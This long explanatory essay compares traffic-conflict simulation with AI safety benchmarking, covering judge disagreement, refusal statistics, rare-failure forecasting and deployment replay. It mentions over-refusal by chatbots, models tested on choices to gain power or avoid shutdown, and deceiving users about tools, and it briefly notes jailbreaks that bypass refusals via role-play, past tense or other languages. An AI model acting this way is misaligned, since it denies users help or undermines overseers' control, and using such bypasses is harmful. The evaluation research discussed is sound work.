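Before-and-after studies can't help an engineer choose between designs that nobody has built. For this purpose the Federal Highway Administration paid for the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model, or SSAM, a free program that looks for conflicts in simulated traffic. An engineer first builds a junction in a traffic simulator, which records the position of every vehicle about ten times a second. For each moment in that record, SSAM does the following:

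1. It moves each vehicle forward for 1.5 seconds at its present speed. A car at 15 m/s moves 22.5 metres.
2. It treats vehicles as rectangles and checks whether any two overlap. If they do, they are on a collision course.
3. It shortens the 1.5 seconds by a tenth of a second at a time until the rectangles no longer touch, which gives the TTC.
4. It follows the pair until the danger has passed, and keeps the lowest TTC and the lowest PET.

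SSAM moves each vehicle along the path it later takes in the simulation. This avoids a weakness of TTC in its simplest form, which can mistake a turning car for one heading straight at the opposite kerb. SSAM then sorts conflicts mainly by angle. Those below 30 degrees are rear-end conflicts, those above 85 degrees are crossing conflicts, and those in between are lane-change conflicts. It also estimates how violent each crash would have been from the vehicles' speeds and directions.

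### Competing designs

The researchers tested SSAM on 11 pairs of designs, running each design ten times in light, medium and heavy traffic. For nine of the pairs, earlier crash research gave some reason to expect one design to be safer.

| Pair | Expected to be safer | Simulated conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Left turns with or without a separate phase | Separate phase | Fewer crossing conflicts with the phase, but more in total |
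| With or without a left-turn lane | With the lane | Fewer rear-end and lane-change conflicts with the lane, more crossing conflicts |
| With or without a right-turn lane | With the lane | Fewer with the lane |
| Crossroads or two offset T-junctions | T-junctions | Fewer at the crossroads, but very few at either |
| Direct left turns or U-turns further on | U-turns | Fewer with U-turns in medium and heavy traffic |
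| Four-way signals or a roundabout | Roundabout | Fewer at the roundabout, except in heavy traffic |
| Three-way signals or a roundabout | Roundabout | Fewer at the roundabout |
| Diamond interchange or one with two roundabouts | Two roundabouts | Fewer with roundabouts in light traffic, far more in heavy traffic |
| Diamond or single-point interchange | Diamond in light traffic, single-point in heavy | Fewer at the single-point interchange |

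The Federal Highway Administration judged that only the right-turn lane's results were as expected, and called most of the others inconclusive. Often the design with fewer conflicts had more severe ones.

The first pair of simulated designs compares an intersection with and without a separate left-turn phase, the treatment that Kentucky tested on real roads. In heavy traffic, the simulated intersection had 5.7 conflicts per 100 vehicles without the separate phase and 22.4 with it. An engineer who went by total conflicts would have rejected the new signals, while one who counted only crossing conflicts would have approved them and missed the increase in other conflicts. Kentucky's crash records support neither conclusion, since left-turn crashes fell greatly and total crashes fell slightly or not at all.

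Conflicts failed more clearly to track predicted crashes at the four-way roundabout. In heavy traffic, standard crash models predicted 1.3 crashes a year at the roundabout and 4.1 at the traffic signals, but the simulation produced 134 conflicts an hour at the roundabout and 93 at the signals. The increase came from lane-change conflicts, which rose from 20 to 96 as drivers joined and left the circle.

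In 2001 Persaud and colleagues studied 23 real American intersections that had been converted to roundabouts, most of them without signals before the conversion. After correcting for regression to the mean, they found about 40 per cent fewer crashes and 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. This is partly because vehicles at a roundabout meet at lower speeds and shallower angles. SSAM's estimates reflected some of this effect, since estimated crash severity was 11 per cent lower at the simulated roundabout in heavy traffic, but a count of conflicts does not measure severity.

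The agency recommended developing a single safety index combining the number of conflicts with their type and severity. Researchers would need to weight each type of conflict, and they could set those weights properly only by comparing conflicts with crashes. Kansas City's ratios differed by a factor of about 500 between types, so the choice of weights could easily change which design ranks as safest.

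### Eighty-three intersections in British Columbia

The researchers also compared simulated conflicts with real crashes. They modelled 83 four-way intersections with traffic signals in British Columbia in the VISSIM traffic simulator, and ran the morning peak hour five times for each. The intersections averaged 56 simulated conflicts an hour and 38 real crashes a year. The crash figures came from insurance claims, which are more complete than police reports. The table shows how closely the intersections' rankings by simulated conflicts and by ordinary traffic counts matched their rankings by crashes of each type, where 1 would be a perfect match.

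| Crashes | Rank correlation with simulated conflicts of that type | Rank correlation with daily traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Rear-end | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Lane-change | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Crossing | Too few conflicts to test | 0.50 |

Traffic volume predicted crashes better than simulated conflicts did in every comparison. In models that predicted the number of crashes, traffic volume had an R² of 0.68 and simulated conflicts had 0.41. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a summary of the project, describes the 0.41 as consistent with results from traffic volume in earlier studies. But those studies covered other intersections, and an engineer in British Columbia would have predicted crashes better from the traffic counts that the simulation needed anyway.

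Simulated conflicts also added little to those counts. A model based on traffic alone predicted the conflicts with an R² of 0.75, so they mostly reflected traffic volume. They also rose too slowly with traffic. In the fitted models, doubling the traffic on both roads would multiply crashes by about 3.3 but simulated conflicts by only about 1.7.

The researchers used the empirical Bayes method to find intersections with more crashes or simulated conflicts than their traffic would suggest. It flagged 20 intersections for crashes and 12 for conflicts, with only one on both lists. Two random lists of those lengths would share about three. When the researchers ranked all the intersections by the size of the excess, the correlation between the crash and conflict rankings was practically zero. The agency considers this test somewhat unsuitable, because the models for crashes and conflicts curve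 in opposite directions as traffic grows. Even so, the results give no sign that SSAM identified these intersections, which are the ones engineers most need to find.

The comparison was unfair to SSAM in one respect. The researchers simulated only the morning peak, while the traffic model used the whole day's volume, and the morning peak was a much smaller share of the day's traffic at some intersections than at others. Simulating more of the day would probably have improved SSAM's results. Giving the traffic model only the morning volumes would also have made the test fairer, but the agency did not report a test like that.

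### Drivers who cannot make mistakes

Crossing crashes made up 20 per cent of all crashes in British Columbia, but crossing conflicts made up only 0.2 per cent of simulated conflicts. This is largely because developers wrote the simulators to predict queues and delays, so simulated drivers always see other vehicles, obey signals and wait for a safe gap. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues note in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety* that common simulators lack components essential for analysing safety.

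Astarita and Giofré (2019) note in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* that simulated drivers never look at a phone, speed through a red light, drift into the wrong lane or run off the road. Many real crashes begin in one of these ways, often between vehicles that would never have come near each other if both drivers had been paying attention. After Kentucky installed its left-turn phases, the only left-turn conflicts left to count were those caused by drivers running the red light, and a simulator whose drivers obey every signal would show none.

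The simulators did produce crashes, but these were software errors in which vehicles drove through each other because the program handled lane changes crudely or ignored part of a vehicle's length. In one simulation of heavy traffic at an intersection without a separate left-turn phase, this happened 649 times an hour. The researchers deleted these events, along with conflicts at very low speed, and in many tests they deleted more than half of what SSAM had found.

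They also tried to prevent false crashes by adding rules about when drivers must give way. At one typical intersection, raising the number of rules from 8 to 32 cut false crashes from 28 an hour to 6. It also cut crossing conflicts by 82 per cent, from 22 to 4, although the road and its signals had not changed. Kentucky's engineers got almost the same reduction in left-turn conflicts by changing real signals.

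The choice of simulator mattered even more. The researchers modelled five American intersections in four simulators and counted the conflicts in the morning peak.

| Intersection | Vehicles an hour | VISSIM | AIMSUN | Paramics | TEXAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and Fair Oaks | 6,425 | 185 | 558 | 352 | 1,972 |
| Roswell and Abernathy | 5,260 | 181 | 997 | 565 | 2,242 |
| Briarcliff and North Druid Hills | 4,365 | 85 | 271 | 427 | 2,178 |
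| Ryan and Davison | 2,613 | 78 | 143 | 45 | 206 |
| Lafayette and Fulton | 1,975 | 59 | 128 | 46 | 138 |

For the same intersection and traffic, the highest of the four simulators' conflict counts was up to 26 times the lowest. An engineer might accept that if the simulators ranked the intersections in the same order, but they disagree about the order of the three busy ones, where an engineer would most need their help. All four rank those three above the two quiet intersections, but an engineer could get that from a traffic count.

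Astarita and Giofré propose adding the missing driver errors to the simulation. In their method, a simulated driver stops reacting for a set time and continues at the same speed. The program checks what the vehicle would hit, including barriers and vehicles in other lanes, and adds up the energy of the resulting crashes. Their early case studies agreed well with crash statistics. The method accounts for both driver error and crash severity, but its results depend on the analyst's assumptions about how often drivers lose attention and for how long. If a new design makes drivers more or less attentive, the simulation won't reflect that effect unless the analyst already knows about it.

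## Refusal rates and attack success rates as measures of AI harm

A safety benchmark for AI models resembles a traffic simulation, because testers create the events they count instead of waiting for real ones. They start with a fixed list of harmful requests, such as the 520 in AdvBench or the 400 in HarmBench, and send each one to a model. In an attack benchmark, they first disguise the request, for example as part of a role-play. A second AI model, the judge, classifies each response as harmful or not. If the judge finds 26 harmful responses to 520 requests, the attack success rate is 5 per cent. If every other response counts as a refusal, the refusal rate is 95 per cent.

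### The automated judge

These rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. One judge marks a response unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, another if it raises any ethical concern, and a third if it gives almost any answer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 open models with every combination of the five sets of prompts and the five judges.

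The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own judge classified 97 per cent of the responses to its prompts as unsafe. The other four judges classified 45, 35, 29 and 12 per cent of the same responses as unsafe. Across the whole study, changing the judge moved the score more than changing the prompts did for eight of the 13 models, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison only suggestive.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated judges with human labels on 1,040 responses from two models under attack. The human labels put the attack success rate at 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 per cent for the other, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. All eight judges agreed that 918 responses were harmless and 10 were harmful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that people had labelled harmful. Similarly, the eight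 traffic teams in Malmö disagreed mostly about which events were conflicts.

A judge can also get the total nearly right while misjudging most of the harmful responses. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 responses that people considered harmful and flagged 45 that they considered harmless. These errors largely cancelled out in the total, as they did in the Kansas City crash predictions. The tool flagged 58 responses, 13 of them correctly, which gives a success rate of 5.6 per cent, not far from the human figure of 4.6 per cent for both models together. HarmBench's classifier was right about 27 of the 33 responses it flagged, yet its rate of 3.2 per cent was further from the human figure.

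The attack success rate also depends on the threshold for counting a response as a success. When one judge scored responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, and counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judges against about 6,600 human labels and found that their accuracy was close to chance. This result covers only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which are harder to classify than a typical sample.

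All this makes it risky to compare scores from different tests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that are not comparable. A difference in the number of attempts is enough to make them incomparable. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working each time, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. One tester could therefore report 1 per cent and another 63 per cent for the same model and attack.

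### What the scores leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 79 per cent reduce safety to a pass or fail, and that 68 per cent test a single question and answer, although real users can ask follow-up questions. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. One author coded the benchmarks and a second reviewed the coding, and the paper describes its counts as indicating trends rather than as precise measurements.

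A pass-or-fail score, like General Motors' count of brake lights, does not measure severity. A vague paragraph and a usable set of instructions can each count as one failure.

Yu and colleagues also found that 38 per cent of the benchmarks base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. This makes the definitions less arbitrary but doesn't validate them. A usage policy lists what a company doesn't want its model to produce, but the company doesn't write it by measuring which answers lead to harm.

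A single score can also combine largely unrelated behaviours. HarmBench includes 100 requests for copyrighted text and 56 about chemical or biological harm. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 398 of its prompts and the responses of 81 models. A model that went from answering every copyright request to refusing them all would raise its refusal rate on those 398 prompts by 25 percentage points, even if it refused no more of the requests about chemical or biological harm.

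Stewart and colleagues tested whether one general tendency to refuse could explain which prompts each model passed. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and copyright requests predicted held-out results considerably better. The overall score therefore resembles Kansas City's total conflict count, which mixed events of very different importance. On three similar datasets in the same collection, models passed between 92 and 94 per cent of prompts on average, which left little room to tell one model from another.

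### Adjusting for exposure

A refusal rate says nothing about how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

answered requests per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of queries that make such a request

They illustrate it with Claude 3 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. The last column of this table follows from the other two.

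| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 9,000 |

The last two rows of the review's main table list results of 0.0115 per query for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but the inputs in those rows give 0.0015 and 0.009. An appendix has the two refusal rates swapped, and with those rates the correct results would be 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content. The main table probably has these results in the wrong rows. With either set of inputs, answered requests for sexual content are at least five times as common as those for violence.

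The failure rates in the table differ by a factor of about nine, but the adjusted results differ by a factor of about 800. The adjustment assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts in the same category, but real requests may be milder or better disguised. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat's users are not a representative sample.

The adjustment also omits the harm that follows from an answer. A fuller formula would be:

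expected harms = queries × share making the request × (1 − refusal rate) × harms per answered request

The last term corresponds to the crash-to-conflict ratio. In the table, answered requests for sexual content outnumber those about self-harm by about 800 to one. If an answer about self-harm were more than 800 times as likely to lead to a serious injury, self-harm answers would still cause more of these injuries. A difference that large is plausible, since the ratios in Kansas City varied almost as widely. Frequency also doesn't measure severity, since one answer that helps with an attack could do more damage than thousands of offensive ones.

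Yu and colleagues work through each step from queries to expected cost for one kind of harm, copyright claims against a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year. They assume that 1 per cent of queries try to get around the model's restrictions, which gives 36,500 attempts. At HarmBench's failure rate of 0.6 per cent, the restrictions fail about 220 times. They assume that 0.2 per cent of these failures lead to a legal claim, or about 0.4 claims a year. At about $31,600 per claim, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

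They offer this calculation as an illustration, and its conversion factors are weak. The 0.2 per cent comes from dividing all new federal copyright cases by all online takedown notices, most of which may have nothing to do with AI. The calculation also treats every attempt to get around the restrictions as a request for copyrighted text. The $31,600 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to very large awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which would be about 13 times higher if the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

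Adjusting for exposure can also change what a comparison measures. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts, and the total for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate responses 12.5 per cent of the time. The gap arose from the estimated number of such conversations, which was 46,200 a month for the OpenAI model and 2,300 for the Anthropic model. Per conversation, the figures imply less potential harm from the OpenAI model. The total could help a health agency decide where to look first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would need the figure per conversation.

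### What a clean result can show

Developers sometimes report that a model gave no harmful responses at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much evidence a clean result like this provides. If a model fails on each prompt with probability *p*, and the prompts are independent, its chance of passing all *n* prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing that chance for one possible failure rate by the chance for another gives the likelihood ratio:

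likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₂)]ⁿ

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's failure rate is 0.001 or 0.0005. The chance of seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 59 per cent at the higher rate and 77 per cent at the lower rate. The likelihood ratio is 59/77, or about 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result is equally likely under both rates and so provides no evidence. A tester who began by considering the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate only slightly, from 50 to 44 per cent.

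The same test is much more informative about common failures. If the two rates are 0.01 and 0.005, the chances of a clean result are 0.5 per cent and 7.4 per cent, and the ratio is 0.07. The probability the tester gives to the higher rate should fall from 50 per cent to 7 per cent.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean responses | Clean responses needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
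|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.005 | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.001 and 0.0005 | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.0001 and 0.00005 | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.00001 and 0.000005 | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the rule that, after no failures in *n* trials, the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95 per cent confidence. The same rule gives the estimate of how far driverless cars must travel without a death. For 520 prompts with no failures, the upper limit is 0.57 per cent, so a service that received a million such requests could give up to 5,700 harmful answers.

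A single failure among 520 prompts is also weak evidence about a model's failure rate. It favours a rate of 0.001 over 0.0005 by only 1.5 to 1. Between 0.01 and 0.005, it favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times. But if testers can reproduce the failure, they know that the model is capable of it, which they could not have learned from any number of clean responses.

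These calculations assume independent prompts, and benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. Kaur gives a standard correction for this:

effective number of prompts = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between responses within a family. If each family has 25 prompts and the correlation is 0.1, then 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 2 per cent.

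The test prompts may also differ from what people really ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries and found the benchmark prompts at least three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. Some difference is expected, because the benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks and ordinary users rarely attack a model. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a closer comparison. Without evidence that the test prompts resemble real ones, a model with no failures on the tests could still fail often in use.

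A high attack success rate alone does not make a test better, because the attack may also work on acceptable models. Suppose an attack works on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails on a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11, which is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. If the attack instead works on 85 per cent of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or 0.67, which is weak evidence. Testers can estimate the success rate on unsafe models by trying the attack on a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur found that developers almost never report doing so.

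### Scores compared with real conversations

No published study appears to have compared several models' benchmark scores with the harm those models caused. The closest work concerns mental-health chatbots. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called Ash on four benchmarks and then examined 20,000 of its real conversations. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

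Ash and six general-purpose models all scored close to 100 per cent on two of the benchmarks, so those benchmarks could not separate them. On a third, Ash gave harmful responses to 6.2 per cent of prompts, compared with between 18 and 52 per cent for the other models. The fourth counted direct answers to 30 questions about suicide, and Ash gave fewer than the three GPT-5 models. However, Ash directly answered questions that clinicians considered very low in risk only 5 per cent of the time, while the GPT-5 models always answered them directly, so some of Ash's caution may have been unhelpful.

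An AI judge flagged 800 of the real conversations that might involve suicide risk or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given the user information about a crisis line or similar help in 77 of those 80. The other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

That failure rate depends on the measure of exposure. Three failures are 0.015 per cent of all 20,000 conversations, 0.38 per cent of those flagged and 3.75 per cent of the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. Clinicians also read 600 random conversations and found a risk in six, and Ash had offered help in all of them. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that fewer than 0.5 per cent of all conversations involve a failure. But six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent among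 users who need help.

The study examined real conversations with only one of the seven systems, so it can't establish whether benchmarks predict what happens in use. Its outcome measure is also a proxy, since a user who sees a crisis line may still come to harm. The study does show that an audit can find risks no benchmark author would think of, such as a user referring to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours.

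Other researchers have validated mental-health tests against clinicians' opinions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated simulated conversations to check a benchmark called VERA-MH. The benchmark's automated judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. *K-Bench* (2026) also calibrates its scores to clinicians' ratings, and the judge in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) separated high-risk from low-risk conversations almost perfectly. These results support using software to grade conversations in place of clinicians but, as in Malmö, agreement between raters doesn't show which people are harmed.

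Records of real harm can also help researchers write a test. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, searched two databases of AI incidents and used 13 education-related cases to generate 65 unsafe prompts. Three safety classifiers caught only 48 to 51 per cent of them. More than half of the prompts were about cheating at school, which a general safety classifier might reasonably ignore, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the classifiers catch more serious dangers to children. Incident databases can't be used to calculate a harm rate, because they don't record how many conversations ended without an incident.

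### Training towards a score

Once developers train a model to do well on a benchmark, its score can rise without any change in harm. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and describe this as one problem that affects both benchmarks and training reward signals. A model can get a perfect refusal rate simply by refusing everything, so the XSTest benchmark includes 250 safe prompts that a model should answer. A model can also learn to refuse particular wordings of a request. Kaur cites published attacks that got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense or in another language.

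*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest AI parallel to the CAST trial, where the surrogate improved but more patients died. Four models responded to 250 simulated moments from prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient deliberately stays with a traumatic memory, and three AI judges scored the responses. The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress, with average scores of 0.91 to 1.00. In the most severe cases, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. They often reassured patients that they were safe or directed patients' attention back to the room, which interrupts the treatment.

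The judges also objected to 274 responses that mentioned crisis lines or emergency services during the exercise, but in the audit of Ash, mentioning a crisis line counted as a success. Both judgments can be right, because mentioning one suits a user who is at risk and alone but not a patient in the middle of a therapy session. A benchmark that always rewards it would push models towards the wrong behaviour during therapy sessions.

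Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not compare a model before and after it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has also had safety training, scored 0.72 in the most severe cases and accounted for only two of the 274 objections. There were only six severe cases, the judges often disagreed about what was appropriate, and the study had no patients whose recovery could be measured. The study is good evidence that a high score for one desirable behaviour can hide poor performance on another, but weak evidence that safety training caused the harm. To meet Prentice's conditions, researchers would have to measure patients' outcomes as well as scores, with and without the training.

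Safety scores can also rise because models become more capable in general. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Capability could be a confounder here, as traffic volume was in the conflict studies, so a benchmark should count as a measure of safety only if it predicts harm better than a capability test does.

### What benchmarks do well

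The scores still have some use for comparing models under identical conditions. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the judge that called almost everything unsafe, the models at either end of the ranking hardly moved. One ordinary model stayed among the three safest of the 13 under every combination of prompts and judge, and two models deliberately modified not to refuse stayed among the four least safe. The middle was much less stable, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved by nine places. The average correlation between benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. A buyer can use such a test to rule out the worst models, but a small difference in score is a poor reason to choose between two similar ones.

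Developers can also run the same prompts on every new version of a model to check that an update hasn't made it worse. A judge's errors, like those of observers who miss conflicts, matter little here if they stay constant, but they may change if the new version writes in a different style. Small changes are hard to detect. Kaur calculates that 520 prompts would reveal a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent only 23 per cent of the time, and that a reliable test needs about 3,700 prompts for each version. A rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent would be easy to detect, because failures would increase from about 5 to 52.

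Benchmarks are most convincing for common failures. A model that fails on one prompt in a hundred has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 independent prompts in a row, and most public benchmarks have more prompts than that. Developers could also check these scores against real use with modest effort. If one relevant conversation in a hundred goes wrong, a random sample of 3,000 should contain about 30 failures, enough to tell whether the benchmark's rate is roughly right.

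## Forecasting rare model behaviour and checking it against deployment

A few thousand prompts are enough to measure a failure that happens once in a hundred requests. But the largest AI services answer billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to appear in any practical test can still happen often. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict such failures from a small test. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tried the method on the company's own models.

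### From a small test to a large deployment

A model may answer the same query differently each time, so even a query it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A pass-or-fail test will usually give the same result whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The elicitation probability distinguishes the two cases, much as PET distinguishes a one-second gap from a five-second gap.

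The most dangerous query in a set of 1,000 is usually more dangerous than the worst in a set of 100. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to predict how this maximum keeps growing. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p* and has no upper or lower limit. If Q(*n*) is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, the method assumes that for large *n*:

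ln(1/*n*) = *a* × Q(*n*) + *b*

which rearranges to:

Q(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

Here *a* and *b* are constants, and *a* is negative, so the score rises linearly with ln *n*. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment. They then convert the score back to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The scores for these two probabilities are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41. If this line continues, one query in 10,000 should have a probability above about 1 in 460, and one in 100,000 should have a probability above 1 in 60. A developer who sent each of 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

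The same scores give the probability of at least one harmful answer when users send *n* queries once each:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The probability of at least one harmful answer can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. With a million queries that each have a 1 in 200,000 chance, it is 99 per cent.

### How far off the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. They had a version of Claude trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries designed to get the answer to each one. For most tests, they calculated the probability that a model would reply with one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. They did this using the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which takes much less computation than collecting thousands of replies. They then used between 100 and 1,000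 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

The table shows the typical factor by which the forecasts were off, converted from the paper's average errors on a logarithmic scale. The simpler alternative fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Forecast | Test queries | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 100 | 105 | 256 |
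| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1,000 | 22 | 212 |
| Share of queries likely to produce the sentence's key word | 1,000 | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1,000 | 19 | 330 |

The extreme value method was clearly better than the bell curve, but its typical error, a factor of 22, is still large. If it forecast a probability of 1 in 1,000, the true figure could easily be 1 in 45 or 1 in 22,000. Jones and colleagues report that 72 per cent of their forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. The rest must have missed by a factor of more than 100 on average to make the overall average error so large. Forecasts were more accurate when they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, with 86 per cent coming within a factor of ten.

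The direction of the errors is more reassuring, because a developer deciding whether to release a model would usually rather have a forecast that is too high than one that is too low. The extreme value method underestimated the highest probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

Defining a harmful answer as one sentence is narrow, so Jones and colleagues also sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained the key word. The typical error in this test was only a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities were much larger, which left less room for large errors. The key word is also only a proxy for useful instructions, which are themselves a proxy for somebody getting hurt.

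They also tried the method on misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant, such as a medical or sales adviser, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding being shut down. When no instructions in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, against 0.18 for the bell-curve forecast. The advantage is small, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in a real task.

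Forecasts that are off by a factor of 20 may still rank two options correctly. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models would generate the more dangerous queries for a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79 per cent when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

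### The same curve and different assumptions

The method resembles the crash estimates from PET but avoids some of their problems. Songchitruksa and Tarko had to estimate the shape of their curve, and their results were very sensitive to the shape. Jones and colleagues fix the shape at zero, so they only have to estimate the position and slope of a line. In the example above, doubling the probability of the one-in-1,000 query would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1 in 60 to 1 in 25.

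Fixing the shape parameter at zero makes the estimates steadier but adds an assumption. The curve then has no upper limit, so the forecast probability approaches 1 as the number of queries grows. The method therefore can't show that a model will never do something, even when that is true. The Indiana forecasts had the opposite error, predicting no crashes at intersections that had several. Jones and colleagues justify setting the parameter to zero partly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training. When they plotted the scores from complete replies, many, but not all, of the highest scores fell close to a straight line.

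The biggest advantage over traffic research is that the elicitation probability is the chance of the harmful answer itself, not of a near miss. A developer can estimate it by sending the same query 500 times and counting the harmful answers, which traffic researchers can't do with two cars at a junction. The developer still has to extrapolate from ordinary queries to unusual ones, but doesn't have to infer crashes from close calls as traffic researchers do.

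The choice of queries is therefore critical. In every experiment, the test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same process. Real attackers change their wording after a refusal, and new users bring new kinds of request. If the dangerous queries come from people unlike anybody in the test, the fitted line may contain no information about them, just as a curve fitted to attentive drivers can fail to account for a driver who never looked. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this case.

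They say their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than their tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, twice as far on a logarithmic scale. They expect the method to extend to such deployments, but their errors tended to grow with deployment size.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a model on real queries instead of invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's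 real conversations so the researchers could compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates.

This is the closest AI research has come to what traffic researchers do when they validate conflicts against crashes. It covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

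Across three releases and 20 behaviours, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are always far more common than others, and a forecast that got only this right would also have a high correlation. Traffic volume similarly inflated the correlation between conflicts and crashes.

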